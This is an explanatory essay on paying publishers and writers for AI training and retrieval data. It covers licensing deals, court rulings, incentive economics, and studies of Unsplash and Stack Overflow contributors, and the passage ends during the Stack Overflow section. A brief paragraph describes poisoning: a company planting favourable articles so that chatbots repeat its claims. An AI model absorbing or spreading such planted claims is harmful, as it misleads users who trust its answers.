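# Paying for AI training data and the incentive to write for machines

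## How does text reach a language model, and where could payment enter?

Payment for AI training data means paying publishers, authors and other rights holders for text that companies use to build language models or to answer users' questions. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its predictions are based on patterns in text that people wrote. The companies paid nothing for most of that text, but they have begun to pay for some of it. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than fifty agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They write for Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Payment may keep some people writing who would otherwise stop. It may also encourage writing for machines, which is text that someone produces or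 shapes mainly to influence AI systems or to collect a payment tied to their use of it.

### Training

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a body of text. Developers first cut the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The first stage, pretraining, uses nearly all of a model's training text, typically between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of over 300 billion web pages that grows by three to five billion a month. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, so it misses much of social media.

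Developers discard most of the text they collect. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, made this process unusually easy to trace by publishing every step for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters for spam, odd lengths, internal repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these by topic and quality score, dropped many of the low-scoring documents and repeated some of the best. About 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those crawled, ended up in the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76 percent of that mix and academic papers most of the rest. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together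 supplied 0.04 percent, so a company that paid by the token would send them four cents of every hundred dollars.

A developer can pay for pretraining text through a licence, under which a publisher supplies its archive or permits copying for an agreed sum. American law has not settled whether developers need one. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it had not presented adequate evidence of harm to their market, but he wrote that unlicensed training on protected works would probably be illegal in most cases. Two days earlier, another judge on the same court had rejected concerns about that kind of harm, comparing it to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write. The *Kadrey* order also shows why book licences are hard to buy. Meta's head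 of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on them, but the rights mostly belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and no organization could license on behalf of them all.

Where no licence exists, payment may come later through a lawsuit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a work, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. The settlement covers only acquisition and copying up to 25 August 2025. Anthropic has stated that neither collection of pirated books was in the training data of any model it released commercially, so the settlement compensates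 for copying books and does not set a price for training on them.

A freshly pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training corrects this with a much smaller, curated set of text: questions with good answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Developers commission some of this material by hiring people, for a wage or a piece rate, to write or judge answers. This is the one case in which writing for machines is openly the job. But developers can also use models to generate training examples cheaply, in place of hired writers. Ettinger and colleagues used such synthetic examples when post-training Olmo 3.

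### Retrieval

Text can also reach an answer through retrieval, which involves no training and leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. When a user asks a question, the system searches an index or the live web, fetches a few pages, and gives the model passages from them to use in its answer. A story about last night's school board meeting can appear in an answer this morning through retrieval, but it can enter through training only when a developer next builds or updates a model.

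Operators of AI systems use crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, for both training and retrieval. Cloudflare sorts crawler visits into training, building a search index, and acting on one user's request, with a remainder whose operators do not declare a purpose. Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. Retrieval is smaller but growing fast. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that search and user-prompted fetches together made up 11.92 percent of AI crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.14 percent a year before. These shares are a poor guide to value because a page fetched once for training may affect every answer the model ever gives, while a page fetched for one user's question is used only for that question.

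A fee per page fetched or per use in an answer is practical for retrieval, because the site's owner can log each visit and the AI company knows which pages it gave the model. Training is harder to charge for by use, because a trained model contains no record of which texts influenced a given sentence. Outsiders often cannot even tell whether a text was in the training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual disclosure for a proprietary model as a cutoff date, a token count and the main sources.

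This difference has led some in publishing to give up on being paid for training. Woahn (2026), in *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content*, argues that training brings lump sums and that lasting income will come from use, when a model solves somebody's problem. He co-founded a company that sells publishers a service of that kind. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects that retrieval is useless without a trained model to read the pages, so charging only for retrieval treats the training text as if it had been given away. The objection is sound as a claim about who deserves what, but it doesn't make the training share any easier to measure, and a fee has to be based on something measurable.

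### Fixed and marginal payment

What a payment depends on matters more for future writing than its size. Suppose a writer has published forty gardening guides on her own site. One AI company offers her $6,000 for the right to train on all forty. Another offers $150 for each guide it adds to its training set, including any she writes later. The two offers are worth the same for the forty guides she has already written.

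They part ways at the forty-first. A careful new guide takes her twenty hours, which she values at $300, and brings in $200 from readers, so without AI money she would not write it. The $6,000 leaves that decision where it was, because she keeps the sum whether she writes or not and the next guide still loses her $100. Under the other contract the next guide brings in $350 against a cost of $300, and she writes it. Put generally, let *r* be what readers pay for one more work, *c* what the work costs to produce, and *p* the AI payment that arrives only if the work exists. She writes when

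*r* + *p* > *c*.

A lump sum doesn't affect the choice of whether to write, because the writer gets it either way. Economists call *p*, the extra money from one more unit of work, a marginal payment.

The reasoning is older than AI. In 2002 seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, applied it to a law that had extended American copyright by twenty years for both old and new works. In their paper *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002) wrote that once a work exists, further compensation "is simply a windfall". They considered two ways a windfall might still lead to new work, and both look stronger for AI than they did for copyright.

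Paying for old work can encourage new work in two ways. First, an author who sees old books earn money may expect the same from the next one. Akerlof and colleagues thought this effect trivial for copyright, which already lasted so long that making it perpetual would have added at most 0.12 percent to its value. Payment for training, however, started from nothing. An author who receives $3,000 for an old novel may well expect something for a new one, and that expected payment enters her decision just as *p* does. Second, the money can fund new work by people who cannot borrow. A company that can borrow will fund every project likely to pay for itself, with or without a windfall, and has no reason to fund the rest. Akerlof and colleagues made an exception for the starving artist who cannot borrow, and many freelancers and small newspapers are probably closer to that artist than to a media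 company.

Many real contracts fall between the gardener's two offers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) puts OpenAI's licence with News Corp, for example, at an estimated $250 million over five years. A licence that runs for several years may pay nothing extra for one more article, and so give the publisher no added reason to write it. But it still gives the publisher a good reason to stay in business, because a publisher that closed its newsroom would have little to offer at renewal. Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, conclude that a market for future supply would serve creators better than payouts for past infractions.

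Marginal payment can make hasty work more profitable than careful work, and the gardener will soon notice. A hasty guide takes four hours of her time, worth $60, and earns $20 from readers. If the company still pays $150 for it, she clears $110, compared with $50 for a careful guide. A careful guide takes twenty hours, and in that time she can write five hasty ones and clear $550.

### Money, traffic and influence

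A fee is only one reason to write for machines. The clearest case of writing for money is a creator who has lost all her direct sales because of AI. In the economic model of *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), she leaves the platform if it pays nothing for training data, but stays to supply data if the payment covers her costs.

Traffic is the older reward, and for decades site owners let search engines copy their pages in exchange for it. A hotel that rewrites its website as short answers to the questions travellers ask chatbots does so for the same reason. It wants the chatbot to name it and link to it, so that people book rooms. This depends on retrieval, because a model that draws only on its training does not fetch a page to link to. But Brookings reports that the rate at which people click through from AI systems to publishers' sites had fallen sixfold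 by the end of 2025.

Another motive for writing is influence. A supplement maker, for example, might post dozens of articles calling its product safe, in the hope that chatbots will repeat the claim. It gains when someone believes the answer, even if it receives no fee and nobody visits its site. It can use both routes, and planting text in training data to change how a model behaves is called poisoning. Withholding a fee would not deter the supplement maker, because it would write for nothing and would probably pay to have its articles included.

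### Marginal contribution and Goodhart's law

An AI company that wanted the gardener's careful guides and not her hasty ones would try to pay for what each guide adds to the model. The term for this is marginal contribution: how much better a model becomes when one work or one source joins everything else it has. If *v*(*S*) is the quality of a model trained on a collection *S*, the marginal contribution of work *i* is

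*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*).

Another hasty guide to pruning roses would score close to zero in a collection that already holds hundreds. The only guide to an obscure plant might score higher, even if few people read it.

A single work's measured contribution to a model is nearly always tiny. According to Futurism's *Book Worms*, an expert witness for Meta testified that one book changed its model's performance on standard tests by less than 0.06 percent, no more than noise. Meta argued that no author's work therefore had any economic value by itself as training data. Yet the court's order in the same case quotes Meta employees calling books the best resource they could think of and pressing to get more of them quickly. Both can be true when works can substitute for one another, because losing any one then hardly matters even though losing all of them would matter a great deal. Paying each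 author only for her own marginal contribution can then pay out far less than the books are worth together. Economists have proposed other rules for dividing the total, including the Shapley value.

Measuring a single work's contribution exactly is also impractical, because it would mean training the model once with the work and once without it. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their larger Olmo 3 model once cost about $2.75 million. There are cheaper ways to approximate a work's contribution, but *Market Design for AI* (2026) points out that research on them focuses on how to divide credit fairly over a fixed dataset and doesn't consider how knowing the rule would change what people produce.

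A workable contract therefore bases payment on something easier to count, such as words, page fetches or a quality score. This runs into Goodhart's law, that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed this in 1975 about monetary policy. A measure can stand in for quality while the two rise and fall together, which lasts only until someone profits from raising the measure without raising quality.

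The Olmo 3 data include two measures of quality that work now but would be easy to game if payment depended on them. The first is the number of copies. Ettinger and colleagues cite research finding that text copied widely across the web tends to be of higher quality, presumably because people copy what they find useful. If each copy earned money, people would make more copies. The second is a score from a classifier, a small program that the team trained to tell good text from bad. Their examples of good text were mostly questions with answers and conversations with chatbots. The score is useful for filtering pages whose authors had never heard of it. But if the gardener's $150 depended on it, she could rewrite her forty guides as questions and answers and collect the money without adding any information about roses.

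## Who is paid for AI use of their work today, how much, and for what?

The largest known licence for text is OpenAI's with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*. Quartz puts its value at more than $250 million over five years, citing the *Journal*'s reporting on its own parent company. Buyers and sellers seldom publish their contracts, so most known prices come from journalists' sources and a few from company accounts.

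Some deals become public through leaks. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports that Condé Nast's departing chief executive disclosed that agreement at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. Two attendees or their colleagues apparently told the press, but nobody has disclosed the price. In November 2026, two people revealed Anthropic's licence with the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to the trade magazine *Adweek*. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, notes that neither side gave the sum or the length of the contract.

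It is disputed whether Google's €40 million deal with Mediahuis, a Belgian newspaper group, pays for AI use. Cochez (2026), in *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google*, cites an internal Mediahuis document according to which Google agreed to pay the money to compensate for copyright infringement by AI bots. Mediahuis answered that the money covers only the use of its articles in Google News Showcase, a free news service. In a follow-up, *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan* (2026), Cochez maintains that the document contradicts this.

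The table lists ten agreements. Besides the articles above, its sources are Tobitt's (2026) running list of deals and lawsuits, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, and Katz's (2026) *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*.

| Buyer | Seller | Sum | Basis of the sum | Term | Use covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | Over $250 million in total | Reported | Five years from 2024 | Training and display in answers |
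| Meta | News Corp | Up to $50 million a year | Reported | Three years from 2026 | Use in Meta's AI products |
| Google | Reddit | About $60 million a year | Reported; Reddit confirmed a total of $203 million for all its data licences | Two to three years | Training and live access to posts |
| Amazon | The New York Times | $20–25 million a year | Reported | Several years | Training and display in Amazon's products |
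| Microsoft | Informa, owner of the scholarly publisher Taylor & Francis | $10 million at first | Reported; Informa expected over $75 million from all AI deals that year | Not public | Access to data |
| Meta | People Inc., a magazine publisher | Not public | People Inc. confirmed $52.7 million in one quarter for all "licensing and other" revenue | Several years | Unlimited access for Meta's Llama models |
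| Google | Mediahuis | €40 million | Reported from an internal document | Not public | Disputed |
| Google | CNN | Not public | None | Several years | Experimental AI features in Google products |
| Anthropic | AP | Not public | None | Not public | Live polling data on election night |
| Meta | Condé Nast | Not public | None | Several years | Not public |

The firmest figures here are Reddit's, from the prospectus for its stock market listing, and People Inc.'s, from an earnings call. Both are totals covering several agreements. People Inc. named both Apple News and Meta as large contributors to its $52.7 million, so Meta's payment could be anything up to a sizeable part of that.

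### From archives to live access

AP's sales to several AI companies show how the market has moved from archives toward current information. In 2023 AP licensed its archive to OpenAI. In January 2025 Google announced that AP would supply a real-time feed for its Gemini models. AP's deal with Anthropic covered polling data that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, used to answer questions on the night of the midterm elections. Ehsan found no mention of the archive in the report of that deal.

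Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's content licensing business, keeps a spreadsheet of announced and reported AI content licensing deals. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from his newsletter Media and the Machine, put the total at 91 in June 2026. News accounted for 48 of them, music and audio for 16, and images and video for 12. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Kelly counted 12 new deals in 2023, 28 in 2024 and fewer in 2025, and projected 36 for 2026. Deals that give the buyer live access or require it to credit the source rose from 2 of 12 in 2023 to 11 of 28 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and were projected to reach 34 of 36 in 2026.

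By September the spreadsheet held 99 deals. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports Kelly's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of deals now emphasize training, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included it. A deal can include training without emphasizing it, so the fall may be smaller than it looks, but the rise in live access is clearer.

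Kelly's count also leaves out private deals. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told him there could be 50 to 100 of those for every public one. If that guess is roughly right, public deals are only one or two percent of all deals. A company that announces its news partnerships but keeps its archive purchases private would produce the same trend in Kelly's spreadsheet without changing what it buys.

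There are good reasons to think that buyers' preferences really have changed. A developer usually has old articles already, because its crawlers copied them years ago, so a training licence for them mostly buys protection from a lawsuit. Earlier crawling can't supply data that doesn't exist yet, such as tonight's polling data. Publishers can also withhold new pages more easily than they can recover old ones, and many have blocked Anthropic's crawlers, according to Ehsan.

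The law is probably part of the reason too. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, law professor Sag (2025) is generally sceptical of licensing but accepts that there is a plausible case for it when a system quotes or closely paraphrases a page it has just retrieved. Anyone can then see the resemblance between the page and the answer. Sag adds that several of the deals usually described as training licences were mostly about reliable delivery. His example is Reddit, which does not own the copyright in its users' posts and so could never have sued Google for infringing it. Reddit sold convenient access.

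Buyers also have commercial uses in mind. Meta has been introducing Muse, a personal assistant that helps people shop, and a publishing consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support its shopping features. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, gets sales leads through its deal with OpenAI. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can request a quote through a button in the answer. Kelly expects more sellers to accept customer referrals as part of their payment.

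### What the courts have decided

The price of a training licence depends on what a developer may do without one. In the United States, the fair use doctrine permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market. If training is fair use, a publisher can't charge for permission to train, but it can still charge for fast delivery, access to paywalled pages, or settling a lawsuit.

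Two district court rulings in June 2025 mostly favored AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of them from pirate sites. On that reasoning, a company that obtained its copies lawfully would owe authors nothing more for training on them. Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* for lack of evidence of market harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each judge ruled on the facts before him, which leaves later cases open.

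Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was therefore over piracy. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), it pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of the books. At the reported rate, News Corp would need thirty years to receive as much from OpenAI.

The next important ruling favoured a publisher. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the first American appeal on whether AI training is fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that answered questions in plain language. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo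 had a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractors took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes.

The court held that 2,243 of those headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. The opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, gave weight to the fact that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a highly similar purpose. Ross had argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only passages from public court opinions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that this argument failed because Westlaw used headnotes to help people find law, Ross used them to build a tool that did the same, and the training step in between did not give the copying a new purpose. Ross had taken less than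 a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's headnotes, but this did not help its case. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but used the headnotes because they were quicker.

It is uncertain how much this strengthens other publishers' position, because Ross's system did not generate text, as the court noted. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect parties to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the rights holders' view. The ruling seems most useful to publishers of legal, medical or technical reference works, because a developer may want to sell a product that replaces theirs. A novelist would have a harder time showing that a general chatbot serves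 the same purpose as her novel.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes the trial judge's view that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" to count against fair use. Under that rule, each new licence would help later plaintiffs by adding evidence of a market that unlicensed copying harms, so AI companies would have a reason not to sign any. By Brinsa's account, though, the appeals court based its finding of market harm on the narrower ground that Ross tried to replace Westlaw. That leaves open whether harm to a potential market for training data is enough.

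### Payment for new work

Most of these agreements set a fixed payment for a period of years. People Inc.'s chief innovation officer described its contract with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", so Meta pays the same whether People Inc. publishes ten thousand or eleven thousand articles next year, which corresponds to *p* = 0 in the notation of the gardening example.

Kelly calls News Corp's income from OpenAI "gravy", and it costs News Corp almost nothing to earn. News Corp's revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $2.28 billion, according to Ehsan, and its net income was $215 million. If OpenAI and Meta each pay $50 million a year, together they pay $25 million a quarter, or about one percent of revenue. Nearly all of that is profit, so before tax it equals more than a tenth of net income. News Corp decides whether to spend any of it on journalism.

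Live access comes closer to paying for new work, because the buyer is paying for material that hasn't been written yet. An agency that stopped reporting would have nothing to send. But a flat fee pays nothing extra for a fuller feed, so it does more to maintain output than to increase it. Live access also favours writing that goes out of date and has to be produced again, such as election figures, prices, sports results and product reviews, over work like a history of the Ottoman navy, which can go into a training set once and stay there.

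Some sellers want fees tied to use, so that publishers would earn more when AI systems use their work more. Quartz reports that Reddit has discussed with Google and OpenAI a contract that would pay it more as its posts became more valuable to their answers. ProRata, a search start-up, promises publishers half the revenue of its AI search product, although as far as Kelly knows it has not yet paid them. Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licensing pool in November 2026 (Deck 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*). These arrangements are new, and the big bilateral contracts still account for most of the reported money.

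Deals in scholarly publishing are closer to pure archive sales. Besides Informa's agreement with Microsoft, Wiley, another academic publisher, made one deal worth $23 million in its 2024 financial year and a second worth $21 million. Academics mostly write for reputation and promotion, so a publisher's sale of its backlist is unlikely to change how many papers they submit. The Anthropic settlement is even more clearly limited to existing work, since a new novel cannot qualify for it.

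### The writers' share

The settlement does more than most licences to get money to individual writers. An author with three eligible books can expect about $9,000, minus deductions and any share owed to her publisher. For most writers this would be a noticeable sum, but it is a one-time payment.

Newspaper licence fees go to the publisher, because employers normally own what their staff write. A reporter at *The Wall Street Journal* therefore receives part of OpenAI's money only if News Corp passes it on through pay, bonuses or new jobs. The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) asks why many reporters are still short of money, and employers' ownership of the rights is a large part of the answer.

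The gap between who writes and who is paid is wider on Reddit. Users own the copyright in their posts, but Google's contract is with Reddit, which can sell access because it runs the site. A user who explains how to repair a particular boiler adds to what Reddit can sell, but the contract gives her no added incentive to write another explanation.

Individuals who try to sell their data directly earn very little. Vana, a start-up from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets people pool personal data and license it together. Quartz reports that more than a million people have joined and that the typical payout is a few dollars. Vana's chief executive says that one person's data is not worth much on its own, which is an example of the problem of marginal contribution.

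### Publishers without deals

Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School told The European that the market for training licences was still largely limited to famous news sources and to companies that can gather content in bulk, such as the picture agency Getty Images. This is mostly because bargaining is expensive. Lawyers for both sides have to agree on rights, uses and duration whatever the archive's size, and an archive of a thousand articles will rarely justify the expense.

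According to a June 2026 Brookings commentary, local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous and minority media, specialized outlets and publishers in languages other than English are effectively absent from the market. The commentary summarizes a study its author co-wrote for the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank, and cites a European Parliament study which found that selective deals leave developers with biased and incomplete data. Kelly sees mid-sized publishers as the most exposed. Large publishers have lawyers, and small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them, but mid-sized publishers lack the leverage to get a good contract and have too much at stake to give their work away.

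"Absent" is now too strong a word for some of these groups. Tobitt reports agreements between OpenAI and India's two largest newspaper groups, which the trade site E4m valued at about $5 million and $3 million a year, and another with the Brazilian newspaper *Folha*. *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a deal that covers a large portfolio of British and Irish titles. Editor & Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that Apple has offered terms to more than 20 news organizations, some of them local, whose work Siri will use. Most of the new sellers are still large in their own countries, and a contract with the *Times of India* does not bring a small independent paper in Kerala any closer to getting one.

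Publishers can also seek payment by suing. *Folha* sued OpenAI and settled by signing its agreement. More than 30 American local newspaper companies, which own 400 titles between them, have now jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft, sharing legal costs that would stop any one of them from suing alone. Any money they get will probably resemble the Anthropic settlement more than a licence, paying mainly for articles the AI companies have already copied and little for future ones.

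The Open Markets Institute study, as Brookings summarizes it, found that publishers with direct agreements at first got substantially more clicks from AI answers than those without. By the last quarter of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, while click-through rates from AI systems fell sixfold. Publishers without deals still had slightly lower click-through rates, but their rates had fallen by a smaller proportion.

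The early advantage may not have come from the deals, because AI companies signed first with well-known publishers, and people are more likely to click on a name they know. The later fall affected publishers with and without contracts, which suggests that users had less and less need to click beyond the AI's answer. The figures are a year old and predate Google's agreements with Reach and CNN, which are partly experiments in sending readers to the publisher. Editor & Publisher's *CNN announces AI partnership with Google* lists "engaged audiences" as one of the aims. For now, a publisher would be unwise to accept a lower fee in return for promised traffic.

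### Fifteen trillion tokens

Sag thinks the growing list of deals does not prove that AI companies could license all their training text or that the law should make them do so, though publishers' representatives often cite it as proof of both. Any single work adds almost nothing to a trillion-token training set, Sag argues, so a licence is worth negotiating only with someone who holds clear rights to a large collection. There are few such owners, and even together they do not have enough text.

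His example is Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that much. That works out to about 47 million tokens a year, or nearly 100,000 words a day, which is plausible for a large newsroom. A hundred publishers of that size would still need more than 3,000 years.

Judging by prices, too, AI companies can pay rates like Amazon's for only a small, valued part of their text, not the bulk of it. If Amazon's $20 million a year bought access to 170 years of the *Times*, all written at today's pace, it would cover about 8 billion tokens at a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens for one model would cost around $37 billion a year. This crude estimate overstates the price of training, because part of Amazon's fee pays for display, but even a tenth of that amount would be more than twice the Anthropic settlement,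 every year.

Publishers can reasonably reply that nobody has to negotiate with every writer. Brookings points out that a law could set a price, or a collective body could license many works at once, as music publishers have long done. Sag doubts that a collective body could divide the money sensibly, since no one can reliably trace an output to the works behind it. The 316,000-year figure concerns quantity and has no bearing on this objection. Brookings also argues that AI companies depend on a continuing supply of good human writing and will suffer if they let it shrink. This is true of the companies as a group, but each would still prefer that a competitor pay for the newsroom.

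Counting tokens also understates the value of what publishers have to sell. Meta's staff, for instance, valued books above other sources. A developer might reasonably license the best few percent of its text and take the rest from the open web, which is roughly what the largest deals amount to. This is compatible with Sag's claim, which is only that a leading model could not be trained on licensed and public domain text alone.

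Sag's argument that licensing is infeasible may matter more in court than in negotiations. Ross lost in part because it could have used free material instead, and the appeals court, contrasting ease with necessity, wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying". A developer that could show it had no adequate substitute for the open web would be in a better position than Ross, at least on that point. Sag does not claim that the infeasibility of licensing settles whether training is fair use, and a court could accept all his figures and still require developers to pay.

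## Do creators produce less when models train on their work, and does payment reverse it?

Most people whose work goes into training data have no contract and are paid nothing, so researchers have had more chances to study unpaid training than paid. The best evidence comes from Unsplash, a website where about 360,000 contributors have posted photographs that, with few exceptions, anyone may use for free. In August 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train AI. Unsplash did not pay contributors or let them opt out, though they could delete their pictures or close their accounts. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) traced what these contributors did over the next three years.

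### Photographers on Unsplash

Unsplash searched its database for photographs that an editor had featured on the site and that software had labelled as nature with more than 90 percent confidence. The search stopped at 25,000 results without sorting them, so which eligible photographs got in was nearly a matter of chance. This created a natural comparison group. Peukert and colleagues compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one photograph in the dataset with 3,754 who had eligible photographs but none in it. Unsplash also offered its whole collection to researchers for non-commercial use, so the study measures the effect of the more open, commercial release.

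Neither group's uploads had changed much in the eighteen months before the release. Afterwards, the affected contributors uploaded about 1.1 fewer photographs a month relative to the comparison group, a fall the researchers estimated at 38 percent. The drop was immediate and lasted. Nearly all of it came from people who kept their accounts but posted less, since only about 4.5 percent of the affected accounts had gone by May 2023, compared with 3.8 percent of the others.

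The 38 percent estimate may be too high. Photographs were selected at random, so prolific contributors were more likely to have one in the dataset. The affected group had been uploading 3.44 photographs a month and the comparison group only 1.33. If everyone's uploads had halved for an unrelated reason, the affected group would have lost 1.72 a month and the comparison group 0.67, and the main method would have attributed the difference, about 1.05, to the dataset. Peukert and colleagues also ran a model of proportional changes and found broadly similar results, but these were sensitive to the most prolific contributors. A safer figure is the 22 percent fall among people with exactly one photograph in the dataset, who had been uploading about 1.4 a month, much like the comparison group. Among people with several photographs in the dataset, uploads fell by 45 percent.

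Professionals reacted more strongly. Affected contributors with an "available for hire" badge cut their uploads by about 1.6 a month, compared with 0.7 for those without one. The overall effect also grew, from 34 percent to 49 percent, after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion made it possible to generate images on a home computer. Both patterns suggest contributors were worried about competition from AI.

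In October 2022 Unsplash opened a paid tier, Unsplash+, whose licence forbids AI training. Affected contributors were three times as likely as the comparison group to join it, but the dataset may not explain the whole difference, because they were already more prolific and joining required Unsplash's approval. Photographers moving new work from the free tier to the paid one could also account for some of the extra fall after August 2022.

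Peukert and colleagues found the Instagram accounts of 1,084 Unsplash contributors and saw no measurable change in how often the affected photographers posted there. They warn that this sample probably leans towards less active users, but the result suggests that people withdrew from Unsplash and kept taking photographs. A developer that relies on Unsplash still loses those pictures, but the public loses much less than if the photographers had stopped working.

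Judging by their keywords, the photographs that the affected group still uploaded became about 5 percent more similar, on average, to the pictures already on the site. The number of close matches rose by 14 to 29 percent, depending on how close a match had to be. This was mostly because the mix of contributors changed, since individual photographers kept uploading much the same kind of picture as before. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from the university where one of the researchers works, gives smaller estimates of a 4 percent loss of variety and a 2.5 percent rise in repetition over three years.

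Peukert and colleagues calculate that opening the entire catalogue to commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39 percent. This assumes that all contributors would react as strongly as those in the first dataset, whose work editors had picked as especially good.

Esade points out that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. Their behavior doesn't reveal the motive either, because photographers who feared for their income would have acted much like those who felt insulted. Comments on photography forums at the time were mostly hostile, and several accused Unsplash of exploiting people who had given their work away, but angry commenters are a poor sample.

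It is also unclear how far the result applies to text. Many Unsplash contributors post for exposure and can stop at no cost. But a newspaper that stopped publishing would lose its subscribers, and a staff reporter can't withhold her articles just because she dislikes her employer's contract with OpenAI.

Publishers can keep writing while blocking AI crawlers. In *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, Zhu (2026) examined 9,611 news and media publishers. Among outlets rated high for factual accuracy, 47 percent restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8 percent of those rated low. When an AI company ran separate crawlers for training and search, highly rated outlets were 18 percentage points more likely to restrict the training crawler than the search crawler, compared with 4 points for low-rated outlets. Publishers seem more willing to allow AI crawlers when they might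 get readers in return.

Blocking can lower the quality of the text that developers may freely use, even if publishers write just as much as before. Payment could reverse this quickly, because a publisher only has to unblock a crawler. But Zhu did not observe publishers before and after payment, and accurate outlets may block more partly because they are larger and have more to sell.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

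For text, the best-studied decline is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions and volunteers answer them. Its posts were in the training data of several early language models. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The site had been shrinking since 2016, but at the earlier rate this drop would have taken more than five years.

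The study compared Stack Overflow with a Russian and a Chinese programming site, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's posts were down 25 percent relative to these four sites. By May 2024 it had 30,000 posts a week, but the comparison no longer worked because models had become better at mathematics and easier to access in Russia and China.

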